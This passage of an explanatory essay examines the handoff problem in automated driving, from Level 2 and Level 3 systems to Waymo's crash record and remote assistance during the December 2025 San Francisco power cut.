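Finally, people who have got used to assisted driving may be more willing to accept a car with no driver. Some large American cities are still reluctant to let Waymo in, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But officials there object to traffic disruption and lost jobs, and experience with systems like Super Cruise would not address either concern. Familiarity also has a drawback, since drivers in the four-week Volvo trial became less attentive as they got used to the automation.

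### Lipson and Kurman's case against taking turns

Hod Lipson, an engineering professor at Columbia University, and Melba Kurman argued in a 2016 book, excerpted in Nautilus, that people and machines should not take turns at the wheel. They accept that the two can work well together, as when a surgeon operates with a robotic arm, but say this could work in a car only if each side had clear, fixed responsibilities. Under the staged plans, the car drives until something unexpected happens and then beeps, so the responsibilities shift at the worst moment.

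Lipson and Kurman add that driving is tedious, so people will let the car do as much of it as it can. They cite a rule from naval officer training, never to divide a critical task between two people, because each may assume that the other will act. Skills also fade without use. They conclude that beyond a tipping point, more automation makes a driver more dangerous. In the invented figures for a steadily improving car, risk likewise jumped when handoffs fell from 100 to 10.

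The naval rule doesn't quite fit Level 2, because the driver is formally responsible for everything and nothing is divided. But some drivers on Volvo's test track watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to deal with it, as the rule predicts.

Lipson and Kurman rely heavily on Google's trial with its own employees and the Virginia Tech experiment, which are poor guides to how many people stop watching on public roads.

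A bigger weakness is that Lipson and Kurman compare shared driving with a car that needs no driver, which hardly anyone could choose in 2016 and most people still can't ten years later. For most people, the alternative to shared driving is driving by hand, and crash data haven't settled which of those is safer. Someone who accepts the whole argument could also conclude that carmakers should add no automation beyond emergency braking until driverless cars are ready.

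They also suspect that carmakers favour gradual change because it prolongs their control of an industry that software companies might otherwise take over. They may well be right, but Google had the opposite interest, and we can't judge which path is safer from either motive. In Driverless' *A Fatal Airbus Crash Paints an Ugly Picture*, Lipson calls relying on people in emergencies "false comfort" and perhaps "a convenient legal solution". The legal point still holds, since carmakers now prefer Level 2 largely because the driver stays responsible.

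### Google decides to skip the shared stages

Google said in its monthly report for October 2015 that its tests had led it to develop cars that would drive from one place to another "with no human intervention". It suspected that getting bored people to pay attention was "probably just as hard" as getting a car to drive itself.

Google skipped the stage in which customers supervise the car, but like its rivals it still developed its cars with test drivers on board. So has Waymo, the company that grew out of the project. IIHS researchers identified 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. A human was supervising in 25 of them, according to figures in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A company can train its own staff and limit their hours, though the Uber crash in Tempe shows that paid supervisors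 can stop watching too.

### What Waymo's crash record can and cannot show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
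| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police reports for the same places, excluding motorways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

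Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, reached a similar result by another method. They read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, with a statistical uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. The judgements were subjective, and results varied by city. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, but that figure compares Waymo's crashes in the city with human driving across a wider region that includes Oakland.

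Automatic emergency braking would explain only a small part of the safety gap between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. Critics quoted by Infobae say Waymo's results mostly demonstrate that such braking works, and they object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. By Waymo's figures, however, the braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly 12 percent of the total. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021.

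The point about distracted drivers is stronger, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would presumably come closer to Waymo's record. Waymo's car was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure, although this can't explain why fewer airbags go off.

Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles, which is too few to show much about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over that distance. Waymo's cars had none, but drivers of average skill would also have none about a third of the time by luck.

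The data also include no handoffs to a driver. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the driverless cars they studied. A Waymo car has no driver whose attention can lapse, and such lapses are what make Level 2 and Level 3 uncertain. The data leave out motorways too, where most shared driving has taken place and where Google's employees tested the system that the company abandoned.

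Waymo's record shows that a company can go straight to driverless cars for its customers and have far fewer crashes than human drivers do. It can't show whether Google was also right that the shared version would have been dangerous, because Google never sold it.

Waymo has also outlasted most of the other companies that tried to skip the shared stages. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both ended their driverless programmes after serious crashes. Ford said in 2016 that it would skip Level 3 and have a Level 4 car by 2021, according to Visconti in *Ford promises a Level 3 autonomous future (eventually) by 2028*. Ford closed its self-driving affiliate, Argo AI, in 2022. Skipping the shared stages is possible, but it takes a lot of money and patience.

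### Why carmakers disagree about Level 3

Level 3 is where the two paths are hardest to tell apart. The car does all the driving in a limited domain, as a Waymo does, but a person has to stand by. By December 2026 carmakers had split over whether to sell it:

| Carmaker | Position on Level 3 |
|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class and EQS |
| BMW | Dropping Personal Pilot from its revised 7 Series |
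| Stellantis | Shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025 |
| Ford | Plans eyes-off driving for 2028 |
| General Motors | Plans eyes-off driving for 2028, starting on motorways |

Mercedes-Benz had gone furthest, offering Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022 at up to 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h. In the United States, the system worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

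News reports conflict on what Mercedes will do next. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says the company will skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* says it hasn't given up on Level 3 and is developing a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no date. Auto.cz cites several statements by Mercedes managers during 2026, so a long pause in Level 3 seems more likely than an end to it.

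General Motors will start with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. It then plans to extend the system to its pickups and other large SUVs, and gradually to more kinds of road, according to 4troxoi's *Ποια μάρκα μετατρέπει τα αυτοκίνητα σε «ρομπότ»*. GM is also studying how drivers respond to the handoff. Hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a wraparound simulator while engineers recorded their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress, according to Times Leader's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*.

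Ford's date is somewhat uncertain. In 2024, its chief executive, Jim Farley, expected to offer Level 3 in 2026, and then only in good weather, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ford says drivers will be able to take their eyes off the road*.

China's government cleared Level 3 driving for the first time in December 2025, TimesLIVE reported, approving two models for trials on designated roads: a Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing's traffic jams and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Similar limits put off buyers in Germany, so the trials may provide more evidence about handoffs than about demand.

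These decisions are weak evidence about whether Level 3 is safe, because the companies that pulled back mostly gave financial reasons. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest. Mercedes-Benz said that Drive Pilot offered too little benefit. Other executives and experts argue that passing control back and forth is unsafe, but too few people have driven a Level 3 car for anyone to check this against crash rates.

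The commercial and safety reasons are connected, though. Drive Pilot was unpopular partly because it was slow, and going faster makes a safe handoff much harder. Suppose a car gives its driver 10 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle and then, if she doesn't respond, brakes at 4 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance during 10 s of notice | Distance to stop | How far ahead the car must recognise the obstacle |
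|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Recognising obstacles from further away takes better sensors and more computing power. According to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, Drive Pilot's hardware lacked the computing power for even 100 km/h. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Part of the cost that carmakers describe as a problem therefore comes from giving drivers enough notice.

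A company whose car can drive alone for 10 seconds after asking for help, and then stop by itself, has built most of a Level 4 motorway car. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that it would make more sense to provide Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful. The step to Level 4 is still demanding, because the car would have to reach safety every time without anyone to fall back on.

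### Why broad Level 2 systems are spreading instead

Mercedes-Benz is replacing Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which handles city junctions and traffic lights as well as motorways. It uses cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar, the laser sensor that Drive Pilot needed. The driver must keep watching the road but can use the system on far more journeys.

S&P Global expects systems like this to become mainstream, largely for legal reasons. Carmakers that sell Level 2 systems avoid the liability that comes with Level 3. Countries also have to write the UN's Level 3 rules into national law before anyone can use Level 3 systems on their roads, and only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. Level 2 systems face fewer hurdles once regulators have approved them. In *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial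 model*, Huang (2026) describes the industry as concentrating on Level 2 systems that mimic Level 3 performance while it builds data, revenue and regulatory groundwork.

Competition pushes in the same direction. The Chinese makers BYD and Leapmotor include advanced Level 2 features in the price of the car. Ford says its next system will cost 30 percent less to build than its current one, and the company will fit the hardware to all its new pickups, which start at $28,350. Toyota, Nissan and Stellantis are among the makers preparing supervised door-to-door systems, according to Levin.

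This is a mixed development at best for the handoff problem. A driver who would normally have had 10 seconds' notice at Level 3 may get no warning from the Level 2 replacement. As these systems move into cities, the road signs that show a BlueCruise driver when she will have to take over become less useful, because she may have to do so at any junction.

The systems are also improving, which by Endsley's conundrum makes drivers less likely to be ready to take over. General Motors seems to have a similar worry. Observer reports that the company wants to avoid an "uncanny valley" of autonomous driving, presumably the range in which a car drives well enough that its driver relaxes but still needs her to supervise. Cheap hardware will bring such cars to people who never sought them out, and they may watch less carefully than the enthusiasts in many of the studies with reassuring results.

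On the other hand, these cars need help less often, and their cameras can check where the driver is looking. Some designs also give the driver a regular task. BMW's system, for example, confirms a lane change by checking the driver's gaze. Whether having fewer handoffs makes up for drivers being less ready to take over depends on how often each system needs help and how often drivers fail to give it. Carmakers don't publish either figure in a form that outsiders can compare.

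### Do driverless taxis remove the handoff or move it?

A passenger in a driverless taxi never has to take over, but the car still encounters situations it can't interpret. It may then send a request for help to a person at a screen in an office, possibly far away, so the handoff still happens but no longer to someone in the driver's seat.

That person can help in two ways. In **remote driving**, they steer and brake the car over a data connection. In **remote assistance**, they give information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. Suppose a taxi reaches a street half closed by cones. A remote driver would steer it through the gap. A remote assistant would confirm from the camera images that the left side is open. The car would then plan its own path and brake if someone stepped out.

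Waymo says its remote assistance helps the car understand its surroundings in certain difficult or unusual situations. News stories often blur the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA also put both in one category, which Teoh and colleagues want to change.

The distinction matters because an assistant can't answer quickly enough to prevent a collision. If the answer takes 10 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 134 metres in the meantime. The car therefore has to avoid crashes unaided and ask for help when it is stationary or has room to wait. This makes the assistant's task more like the unhurried takeovers in the Southampton experiments than the emergencies in most other simulator experiments. But like the captain of Air France 447, who returned to the cockpit after the trouble had started, assistants join each situation partway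 through and see only what the screens show.

Remote workers can also make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed. And some situations develop too fast for anyone outside the car to help. In October 2023 a human-driven car in the same city threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The manoeuvre was meant to make the scene safer, but a driver who knew someone was under the car would have stayed still.

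Figures on how often self-driving cars get remote help are scarce, and Waymo's safety statistics don't include one. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, one assistant could in principle serve about 33 cars, if they needed help at different times.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions or in the street, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

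Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. So many cars did this at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 15 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,800 an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help after about an hour of driving, so about 1,000 requests arrive every hour and hardly anyone waits. In a power cut, each car asks after every 12 minutes of driving:

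| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 60 min | 12 min |
| Typical time stopped for each request | Under a minute | About 21 min |
| Cars stopped at any moment | About 10 | About 640 |

The cars request help five times as often per hour of driving, but each car spends at least 20 times as long stopped because the assistants can't keep up. Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would leave most of them with nothing to do on any other day.

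Drivers supervising their own cars would not have had to queue, because each car has a person on board and a thousand handoffs can happen at once. A driverless fleet doesn't need a thousand alert people, but one event can overwhelm the few it does rely on. The stranded taxis obstructed a city, which is serious if an ambulance is behind them, but a stationary car at a junction is usually less dangerous than a motorway car whose driver hasn't noticed a stopped vehicle. Such an event hardly shows up in crash statistics. Koopman makes a related complaint in Infobae, that companies' safety dashboards play down traffic jams and minor incidents.

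Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but the cars will also proceed more often without a check that Waymo had previously thought worthwhile.
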